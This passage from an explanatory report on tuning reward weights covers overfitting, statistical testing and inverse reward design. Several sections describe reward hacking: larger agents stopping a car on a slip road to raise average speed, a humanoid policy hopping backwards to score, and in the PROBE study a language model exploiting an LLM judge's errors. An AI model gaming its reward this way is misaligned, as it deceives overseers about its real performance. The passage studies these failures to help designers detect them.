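Even on one task, the best reward function can depend on how the agent is trained. Booth and colleagues tested this with 5,196 reward functions for the hungry, thirsty creature. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state, and repeated the experiment with different values of two training settings. The first, the discount factor γ, controls how much less a reward counts when it comes later. At γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value, and at γ = 0.8 it keeps 11%. The second, the learning rate, controls the size of each update.

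They also compared Q-learning, PPO and two other algorithms based on neural networks, A2C and DDQN, on 107 rewards that participants in the human study had written. For each comparison, they ranked the rewards by outcome and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ. τ is the share of pairs of rewards that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

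| What changed | Rewards compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C or DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO or DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN or Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
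| A2C or Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

A τ of 0.07 means that the two rankings agree on about 53 or 54 of every 100 pairs, barely better than chance. Even the rankings for PPO and A2C, which match most closely, agree on only about 62 of every 100.

Part of this disagreement is probably noise. Each score is an average of ten runs, and chance differences between similar rewards lower the correlation even if the choice of learner has no effect. Comparing two batches of runs with the same learner would measure this effect, but the table of correlations doesn't include that comparison. The outcome also counts every step of training, which favours rewards that agents learn from quickly. The rankings might agree better if only the finished agent's performance counted.

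Some of the differences are certainly real. One reward gave −1 in every state except "neither hungry nor thirsty", which earned 0.1. Over 1,000 further runs with that reward at each setting, the creature was fed on about 24% of steps at γ = 0.8 and on 3% at γ = 0.99.

In another case, the difference between two learning algorithms was partly real and partly luck. Among the 107 rewards, Booth and colleagues picked out one that kept the creature fed for 232,055 steps with DDQN but only 107 with A2C, out of a possible million. They then ran the test 30 more times, and the intervals they report are centred on about 139,000 steps for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. The gap was still large, but it had shrunk by nearly half, from about 232,000 steps to 124,000, as one would expect when researchers pick out an extreme result and repeat the test.

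The 30 participants tried about four rewards each, and almost all added rewards beyond the outcome measure, even though every available algorithm could learn from the outcome measure alone. The researchers examined the 22 people who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. They counted a final choice as overfit if a reward the same person had discarded did better by at least 20,000 steps with any of three standard algorithms. Of the 22, 15 (68%) had overfitted.

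That test is easy to fail, because a typical participant's final choice faced nine comparisons (three discarded rewards under each of three algorithms) and 20,000 steps is 2% of the possible total. Some of the 15 may therefore have been included by chance. But one participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031, a gap far too large to be explained by chance.

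*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* found trial-and-error reward design in all eight papers whose researchers described their process, and it explains how this leads to overfitting. The designer watches one algorithm learn, usually in short runs, and changes the reward until that algorithm drives well. The final agent then trains for longer than any agent did during tuning. If the designer later compares several algorithms on the finished reward, the one used for tuning has an unfair advantage.

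The same study compared how published driving rewards score two simple trips. In one, the car crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards with enough detail to check scored the crash higher. None of the nine demanded a lower crash rate than a rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashing matters less.)

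Fitting the weight to a weak learner could produce such a reward. Suppose a completed trip scores 1, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −λ. A policy that crashes on a fraction q of its trips earns more by driving than by parking only if

λ < (1 − q)/q

Early in training, when the car crashes on half of its trips, any λ above 1 teaches it to stay parked. A designer who tunes λ by watching the car learn will therefore settle on a low value. But rejecting every policy that crashes more than once in 10,000 trips requires a λ of 9,999. The study makes the point more generally that the weight on collisions usually has to rise as the driving improves.

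### When the learner gets stronger

If an agent improves while the reward weights stay the same, it may start to exploit a fault in the reward that a weaker agent never found. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for simulated traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents on each faulty reward and scored them on the intended one. For each reward, they varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

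With five of the nine rewards, larger agents did worse on the intended reward. In four of those five cases, performance fell abruptly as the agents' behaviour changed qualitatively at a certain size. A designer who tuned the weights on small models and saw performance improve smoothly would have had no warning of the drop.

Wrong weights did less harm than wrong terms, though. Four of the nine rewards had the right terms but put too little weight on one of them, and only one of these four led to worse results as agents grew. That reward, for a traffic task, had too small a penalty for changing lanes, and the decline was abrupt. Results also got worse with four of the five rewards that measured the wrong thing or covered only part of the road. Nine cases are too few to settle the matter, and Pan and colleagues chose how wrong each weight would be. Still, this fits Choi and colleagues' sweep,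 where removing a term did more damage than changing its weight.

Increasing model size is also only one way to make a learner stronger. The Atari reward put too little weight on smooth movement, and longer training made the result worse, although larger networks did not. The faulty reward and the intended one rose together at first, then the intended one fell.

### A recipe that carried over

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found a case where tuning transferred, after many where the benefit was hard to see. The study rebuilt Eureka and similar published systems, and ran six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks. Five were each allowed 40 training runs per search, while the sixth, which used less compute, trained one candidate at a time.

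The six systems' results were surprisingly close. REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards and recombines them, did best overall, though it came second to the Reward Design Agent on humanoid tasks. No other system consistently beat another by a clear margin. Later rounds of revision brought less and less improvement. The researchers suggest this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums and the later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

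They then switched 30 design choices on, one at a time, and measured the effect on nine tasks with five seeds each. Some choices came from the published systems and others were new. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the training checkpoint that scored highest on its own reward
- summarising the feedback to the language model
- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its history.

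If none of the 30 choices had any effect, 95% confidence intervals would still make about one in forty look helpful by chance, or 0.75 out of 30. Four looked helpful, which is well above that, though one of them could be due to chance. Some of the other 26 may also help, because many of the effects were too uncertain to judge. But choices that had seemed to help in earlier work often showed no clear benefit with new tasks and a different surrounding system.

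The researchers then tuned their own recipe, starting from the Reward Design Agent. They tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks, changing one choice or a small group of choices at a time. The last configuration, which they called ERA-U, scored 0.21 higher than the starting point on a success scale from 0 to 1. A second version, ERA-S, ranked candidates by the benchmark's own signal instead of a vision-language model's judgement. It was otherwise identical to ERA-U and was not tuned separately.

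With two dozen configurations tested on four tasks, using three to seven seeds each, a configuration could easily score well by luck. One early configuration gained 0.13 and included a check meant to discard bad rewards before training. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates over the whole search, so the gain didn't come from removing bad rewards.

The final recipe nevertheless did well outside its tuning set. ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second across the 21 tasks. They kept those places when the researchers left out the four tuning tasks, and when they left out all seven tasks used at any point in development. Either ERA-S or ERA-U had the highest average on 13 tasks, but an older system did on seven, and every system solved the remaining one.

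This is good evidence that a small amount of tuning can generalise, but the researchers tuned a procedure for writing rewards. The language model still wrote new terms and weights for each task, so the study doesn't show that a particular weight, such as λ_C = 0.3, would carry over to another task. All the tasks involved robots, and the researchers didn't vary the language model systematically, so it is unknown how well the procedure would work with a different model writing the rewards.

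Another analysis gives reason to doubt that the weights themselves would carry over. The researchers measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own reward, using a distance that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy. On the ten robot-arm tasks, the distance grew slightly over five rounds. It fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of system and task, and rose in ten. Being closer to the benchmark's reward also didn't predict a better score. The search found rewards that trained the agent well but were no closer to the goal as the benchmark defines it.

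### What the score leaves out

Success on held-out tasks is weak evidence that the measure of success is a good one, because held-out tasks usually share that measure. ERA-U was tuned on robot arms, but it tied with ERA-S for the highest score on humanoid walking, a very different task. The transfer worked as judged by that score, which was forward speed up to a target of one metre per second.

The two researchers who rated recordings thought that all nine humanoid policies scoring above 75% looked unnatural. The scores came from the benchmark's own reward, which combines posture, speed and low effort. To find out whether the training or the reward was at fault, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place. Both scored about as well as the trained policies, so training a policy to maximise this reward won't necessarily teach it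 to walk.

Of the 73 naturalness ratings on the humanoid tasks, 70 were the lowest possible, so a high score was no sign of a normal gait. Low-scoring policies looked unnatural too, so the ratings don't show that optimisation made the movement worse. The problem was less extreme across all the tasks where raters judged both task completion and naturalness. Of the 75 clips they rated highly for completion, 11 got a very low rating for naturalness.

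The benchmark score matched human judgement better on some tasks than on others. Its rank correlation with raters' judgements of whether the robot had done the job was 0.78 on robot-arm tasks, 0.36 on patient-care tasks, and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. In the care tasks, the raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient, which the benchmark could measure, so a low correlation doesn't always mean that the score is wrong.

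Replacing the score with a model's judgement may not help with strong policies, which matter most. The vision-language model agreed with the benchmark about as well as people did on weak and middling policies. Its average error nearly doubled on strong ones, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the samples were small. A search that relied on such a model would get less accurate scores as its agents improved.

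Pan and colleagues give examples where it is easier to identify what the reward left out. One traffic reward used the average speed of all cars instead of the average commute time. Small agents let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars a little. Large agents stopped the car on the slip road, so traffic already on the motorway kept moving. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the stopped car never reached its destination.

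The paper's insulin example is closer to the cost term in an agent's reward. The agent learned to minimise a patient's medical risk, and larger agents did this better but used more insulin. A patient who pays for treatment cares about the total bill. At the paper's prices of $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger agents used more extra insulin than that for each visit they avoided, so their treatment cost more overall. A designer who had tuned the weights on medical risk would have chosen the larger agent, and by that measure the choice would have been right for every new patient.

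A positive correlation between the score and the real goal does not guarantee that optimising the score will improve the real goal. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined, the faulty reward and the intended one were positively correlated even for the trained agents, yet training still lowered the intended reward. The correlation describes the runs that an agent already produces, while optimisation pushes the agent towards runs where the faulty reward is high and the intended one is low.

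Tuning on four robot tasks produced a recipe that also scored well on tasks not used in the tuning. But a robot can satisfy the measure behind those scores by hopping backwards, and this would still have counted as success in a test on more tasks with the same measure.

### Evidence from language models

Few studies have directly tested whether tuned reward weights overfit for language-model agents. Such tests would be useful because fixed weights are widely used. Lu and colleagues found that earlier work used either fixed weights or rules of thumb, and He and colleagues describe fixed weights as standard when a language model trains on several rewards.

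Tuned weights may overfit less here than in the robot studies. Three penalty weights can't memorise a benchmark the way a network's billions of parameters can, and a team that can afford only eight training runs has fewer chances to pick a lucky one than a team that can afford a thousand. But overfitting could also be worse, because training is so expensive that most of the language-model experiments described so far used one seed per setting. Even a single weight can be set badly if the tuning tasks are all easy.

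Choi and colleagues' sweep comes closest to showing that tuned weights also work on other tasks. The weights they chose while training on mathematics also came first on general tool calling and retrieval, but their leads over the runner-up, 0.44 and 0.22 points, are small enough that they could be due to chance.

The clearest example is in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, where a weight of 0.1 on negative answers barely harmed the 4-billion-parameter model but ruined the 1.7-billion-parameter one. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, the model that failed was usually the larger one, so a designer can't assume that the same weights will be safe on a larger or smaller model.

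## How to tune weights and still trust the result

Tuned weights can turn out worse than expected because the winning score was lucky, the weights suit only the tuning tasks, they suit only one learner, or the score measures the wrong thing. No single check covers all four problems. Luck is the easiest to deal with, since avoiding it mostly requires doing the steps in the right order.

### The procedure

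1. Decide how to judge the agents before training any of them. One possible rule is to take the highest success rate among settings whose agents average under 20,000 tokens and break a rule in fewer than 1% of runs.
2. Divide the tasks into practice tasks for training, a tuning set for comparing settings, and a held-out set. Keep some kinds of task for the held-out set alone.
3. List the settings to try, including β and training settings such as the learning rate, and don't add to the list later.
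4. Train several agents with each setting, using different random seeds, and average their results on the tuning set.
5. Choose a setting by the rule from step 1 and freeze it, along with the units and caps that give the weights their meaning.
6. Train new agents with the chosen setting, and others with a baseline such as the team's previous weights. Use seeds that played no part in the choice.
7. Run both groups on the held-out tasks once, and report success, cost and violations separately, whatever they turn out to be.

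The combined reward can't replace those three numbers, because it changes with the weights even if the agent stays the same. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at an average cost of 0.5 gets a combined reward of 0.75 when λ_C is 0.3, but only 0.15 when λ_C is 1.5.

Eimer and colleagues recommend tuning on at least five seeds. The example in their checklist uses seeds 0 to 4 for tuning and 5 to 9 for testing. They also ask researchers to state the search ranges, give every method the same tuning budget, and publish their tuning code. Equal budgets matter because a new reward with twenty settings to choose from has an advantage over a baseline with one.

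*Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds 100,000 to every tuning seed to keep the tuning seeds separate from the evaluation seeds. It uses 200 trials for each tuning run and at least 1,000 seeds for its evaluation sweeps, which is feasible for simple agents in small simulated worlds but not for language models.

The table shows which failure each check can catch.

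| Check | Lucky score | Unsuited to other tasks | Unsuited to other learners | Wrong measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training seeds | Yes | No | No | No |
| New tasks of the same kinds | Yes | No | No | No |
| New kinds of task | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Retraining with another model or algorithm | In part | No | Yes | No |
| Separate figures for success, cost and violations | No | No | No | In part |
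| People reviewing a sample of runs | No | No | No | If they can see the fault |

A team needs to retrain with new seeds and test on new tasks, because a good result can come from a lucky training run or a lucky choice of test tasks. Held-out tasks don't fix a score that measures the wrong thing, such as the walking score that a robot could earn by hopping backwards.

### How many runs the final test takes

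Suppose the baseline agent succeeds on 50% of tasks and the new one on 55%. A standard test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. For it to detect a real difference four times out of five (80% power), the number of independent runs per setting is about

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The result is roughly 1,600 runs per setting. Telling 50% from 52% takes about 10,000, because the difference enters the formula squared.

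Giving both agents the same tasks reduces these numbers, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. On the benchmark from the previous section, with success rates of 90% on half of the tasks and 10% on the rest, a paired test needs about 560 tasks to detect a 5-point improvement on every task, and about 3,500 to detect a 2-point improvement.

A team with only 100 tasks could run each agent six times on each task. This works if the new weights help equally on every task. If they help on some tasks and hurt on others, the repeated runs measure the effect on those 100 tasks more precisely but give less information about the effect on other tasks.

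These figures compare two particular agents. To compare two sets of weights, the team also has to account for variation among agents trained with the same weights. If their success rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two sets takes about ten training runs per set, even if the team measures each agent's success rate exactly. Detecting a 2-point difference takes more than sixty. A team that does only one run per set can still test the agent it intends to deploy, but it shouldn't claim that the weights are better.

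The search doesn't need this much precision, because picking the worse of two nearly equal settings makes little difference. The team can therefore save most of its runs for the final test.

Detecting rare violations also takes many runs. If an agent breaks no rules in 300 independent runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as 1% (the usual 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of runs). A report of "no violations" should therefore include the number of runs.

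### Looking at the held-out tasks more than once

If the team checks all twenty settings on the held-out tasks and publishes the best score, the held-out set becomes a second tuning set.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes the reusable holdout, a safer way to check held-out data repeatedly. The analyst uses the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For reward weights, it would compare an agent's average on the tuning set with its average on the held-out set. If the two are close, it only confirms that they are. If they are not, it returns the held-out average with random noise added. The team learns so little about the held-out tasks that it can hardly fit its choices to them.

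*The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the reusable holdout can handle a limited number of bad hypotheses, which grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set. That limit matters most to analysts who test thousands of ideas on stored data, and less to a team that has to train an agent for every idea. With 100 tasks and a standard error of 5 points, noise is the more immediate problem. A single final test is simpler than a reusable holdout and usually good enough.

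Thresholdout also deals only with luck in the choice of tasks. An agent from a lucky training run really is better, so its held-out score would agree with its tuning score, and the team would not learn whether the same weights would work in another run.

### Weights chosen on one benchmark

In *COLLATOR*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) froze the reward weights before trying other tasks. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to plan how a group of other models should solve a problem, including which models to use, what each should do and whose output each should read. The reward is success, plus λ_tok times a bonus of up to 1 for using few tokens, minus λ_str times a penalty for complicated plans. A wrong answer gets only part of the token bonus, and a plan that the software can't run gets a negative reward.

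The weights were developed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and kept for five other benchmarks. Training also used problems from other benchmarks, so the results are evidence about whether the weights transfer, but not about whether the trained model does. The table shows accuracy and average token use for three values of λ_tok. Tokens from larger models count for more.

| λ_tok | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K | AQuA (algebra) |
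|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 84.98%, 3,212 tokens | 94.69%, 4,801 tokens | 86.22%, 2,964 tokens |
| **1.5 (chosen)** | **84.32%, 2,148 tokens** | **94.32%, 3,362 tokens** | **86.22%, 2,056 tokens** |
| 3.0 | 72.24%, 1,645 tokens | 86.20%, 2,455 tokens | 77.56%, 1,444 tokens |

Doubling the weight from 0.75 to 1.5 cut tokens by 30–33% and changed accuracy by at most 0.66 points. The standard error is about 0.9 points for each MMLU score and 2.2 for each AQuA score, so a real loss of a point or two is possible. Doubling the weight again, to 3, cut tokens by another 23–30% but lowered accuracy by 8 to 12 points.

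The ordering rule may explain the drop. Suppose success is worth 1 and a wrong answer keeps a share ρ of the token bonus. Ignoring the penalty for complicated plans, a wrong answer that uses few tokens scores up to 1.5ρ at the chosen weight of 1.5 and up to 3ρ at the higher weight of 3.0, while a correct answer that uses many tokens scores 1. If ρ is between one third and two thirds, every correct answer outscores every wrong one at the chosen weight but not at the higher one.

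The chosen weights transferred well, but a designer who tested only on GSM8K would have underestimated the accuracy lost with larger weights. At λ_tok = 3.0, accuracy fell by 8.1 points on GSM8K and 12.1 on MMLU. Doubling λ_str from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on GSM8K and 4.1 on MMLU.

Chen and colleagues report accuracy, tokens and the share of valid plans separately, as step 7 requires. They test on new tasks, though three of the five other benchmarks are also mathematics problems. They use the same planning model and training method throughout, so they don't test whether the results hold for new learners. They also ran the weight sweep on the same test problems as the main results, so it shows how sensitive the results are to the weights but isn't a second independent test.

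### Choosing weights without the final score

In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to pose as an airline customer and get a booking agent to break its rules. The main reward term scores violations by severity. Smaller terms reward the model for leading the agent to use its tools, finding less common violations and sounding like a real customer.

They chose the weights by tracking how often the model dropped its role as a customer during training, how often it repeated itself, and how long its messages were. They did not use the held-out conversations for this choice. Their main outcome measure was coverage, the share of 20 rules that the agent broke at least once in 50 held-out conversations.

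The final scoring used fixed checks to identify violations. Mishra and colleagues point out that these checks share no parameters with the reward, so changing a weight can't change how a violation is counted. But 16 of the 20 checks also supplied the training reward, so a fault in one of them would have affected both the reward and the final scoring.

For the other four rules, a language model acted as judge during training. Two of the researchers later labelled 208 cases by hand and disagreed on only one. The judge matched their shared verdict in 39.6% of cases. It reported violations in 77% of cases, while the researchers found them in 20%. The judge had repeated its answer more than 90% of the time when asked again about the same conversations, so its consistency was weak evidence of its accuracy.

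The model trained with GRPO exploited these errors. One rule required the agent to get explicit confirmation before making or changing a booking. The judge's count of violations of that rule rose from 133 to 302 during training, and the fixed check confirmed none of them. Rescoring with fixed checks lowered the best coverage from 60% to 55%. The same judge scored the held-out conversations, so they had not exposed the fault, and people had to find it.

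Mishra and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty in coverage by running new conversations. They avoided the common method of resampling the same 50 conversations because a resample can lose rules that the agent broke but can't add any. Three samples per method gave coverage of 50%, 50% and 55% for one training method and 55%, 60% and 55% for another. Each method's samples came from a single trained model, so they don't show how much coverage would vary with a new training seed.

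The choice of reward terms again mattered more than their exact weights. Halving or doubling the weight on sounding like a customer changed coverage by at most one rule, but replacing the separate credit for each rule with a single reward for any violation lowered coverage from 45% to 35% with one algorithm.

The researchers then used the same weights on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark built by others. They wrote ten rules from its policy document and trained a larger model to find violations. Training raised the number of rules the model got the agent to break from two to three, and the number of violations from 13 to 29 per 50 conversations. This was a demanding test because both the tasks and the model being trained had changed. However, it shows only that the reward still taught the model something useful, and other weights might have done better.

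### Testing each change before keeping it

Some teams keep changing an agent and have to decide each time whether to keep the change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) studies agents that revise their own prompts, memory, tools and workflows while the language model stays fixed. Its method, TRUST, concerns changes to agents generally, but a team could use the same kind of test to compare an agent trained with new reward weights against the current one.

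A simple rule is to keep any change that raises the score on a validation set. This "greedy" rule keeps many changes that were only lucky. TRUST instead runs the old and new agents on the same tasks and builds up evidence, starting from 1. If D is the new agent's score minus the old agent's on a task, and Y = (1 + D)/2, the evidence is multiplied by

1 + η·(Y − u)/u, where u = (1 − ε)/2

Here ε is the loss the team will tolerate, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each task affects the evidence. TRUST accepts the change as soon as the evidence reaches 1/α. If the new agent is worse by ε or more, Y averages at most u, so the evidence does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

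Suppose ε is 0.1, η is 0.2 and α is 0.01, so the evidence has to reach 100. A task that only the new agent solves multiplies the evidence by 1.24, a task that only the old one solves by 0.8, and a tie by 1.02. Twenty-two wins in a row would be enough, as would 30 wins, 10 losses and 20 ties. Ties help slightly because the aim is only to show that the new agent is not much worse than the old one.

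TRUST also limits errors over many rounds. The team sets a budget q for the expected share of accepted changes that are worse by ε or more. With q at 0.30 and 30 rounds, the first round has an α of 0.01 by default, and accepting changes makes later rounds less strict. If a task may have appeared in an earlier round, TRUST raises u to allow for overfitting. The guarantee holds only if this correction is large enough, and Gao and colleagues don't show how to estimate its size from data.

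The tests of TRUST covered three benchmarks and two models, with 200 validation tasks and 300 held-out tasks in each case. On average, 45.59% of the changes that the greedy rule accepted brought no improvement, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. Final performance differed much less. TRUST gained 24.8 points on average and the greedy rule 23.6, and the greedy rule did better in two of the six combinations of benchmark and model. TRUST accepted only 11–21% of the changes that were real improvements. It is more useful for a team that must justify each change than for one that only wants the highest final score.

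Tests like this get harder to pass as the agent improves. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also studies changes to prompts, code and tools rather than reward weights. One of its rules compares the gain on tasks the agent used to fail with the largest allowed change on tasks it used to solve, and counts all of that change as loss. Suppose the agent succeeds 95% of the time and the allowed change averages 0.1. The possible loss is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, but fixing every failure would gain only 0.05, so no revision can pass. A rule that uses measured losses avoids this particular problem.

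Measuring an agent still takes more test runs as it improves. Cai and colleagues prove that if the agent's average reward is u below the maximum, the expected number of runs must grow at least in proportion to 1/u in the worst case, whatever the testing procedure. Their lower bound is too small to use for planning, but the sample-size formula above gives practical figures. Showing that an agent's failure rate fell from 10% to 5% takes about 430 runs per agent, while showing a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700. The same figures apply to rates of rule-breaking.

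When the validation set is too small, good changes can fail validation, as an experiment on data-science programming problems suggests. Cai and colleagues generated 288 candidate changes by three methods. On a separate set of audit tasks, 26–39% of the changes from each method appeared to meet the target for improvement, though these shares are very uncertain. Only two of the 288 passed validation, which used 48 tasks for each group of candidates. One rejected change had an estimated gain of 0.146 from previously failed tasks, well above the required 0.05, but the lower limit of its confidence interval was 0.038. Further runs supported the improvement.

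The tests in both papers guard against lucky results, but neither would show that a change works on tasks unlike those in the validation set, or that the score measures the right thing.

### Weights as evidence of what the designer wanted

After deployment, an agent can meet tasks unlike any that the team tested. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed inverse reward design for this situation. Their method assumes that designers tend to choose weights that produce good behaviour in the training setting. If w is the set of weights that would express what the designer really wants, the probability of choosing weights w̃ is

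P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(b · V(w, w̃))

V(w, w̃) is the average reward, measured with w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training setting. The number b measures how well the designer chooses weights. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w, given the weights the designer chose.

The two invented tasks show why the training setting matters. On the easier task, with β at 0.1, λ_C = 1.0 and λ_C = 1.5 produce almost the same agent, so a designer's choice of 1.5 there is almost no evidence that they would prefer it to 1.0 elsewhere. But on the harder task, raising λ_C from 1.0 to 1.5 cuts success from 83% to 13%.

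Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. The designer's training map had dirt and grass but no lava. On a new map, a robot that optimised the weights as written drove through lava. A robot that used inverse reward design went around it, because the training map gave no evidence about lava. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed during training gave conflicting readings at some locations, and the robot chose a target on which both agreed.

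This approach helps with unfamiliar tasks, but it is hard to apply to language-model agents because it has to estimate how the agent would have behaved in the training setting under many alternative weights. A planning algorithm can do that quickly in a small grid, but a language model could need another training run for each alternative.

Caution can also lead to the wrong choice. On the harder invented task, a long, correct run scores 0.2 at λ_C = 1.0 and −0.2 at 1.5. A short, wrong run scores −0.1 and −0.15 at the same weights. If an agent can't tell which weight the designer intended and picks the option with the better worst case, it will choose the short, wrong run. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that an uncertain robot could also ask for help. That would work better here, because the agent could ask whether the task is worth the extra tokens.
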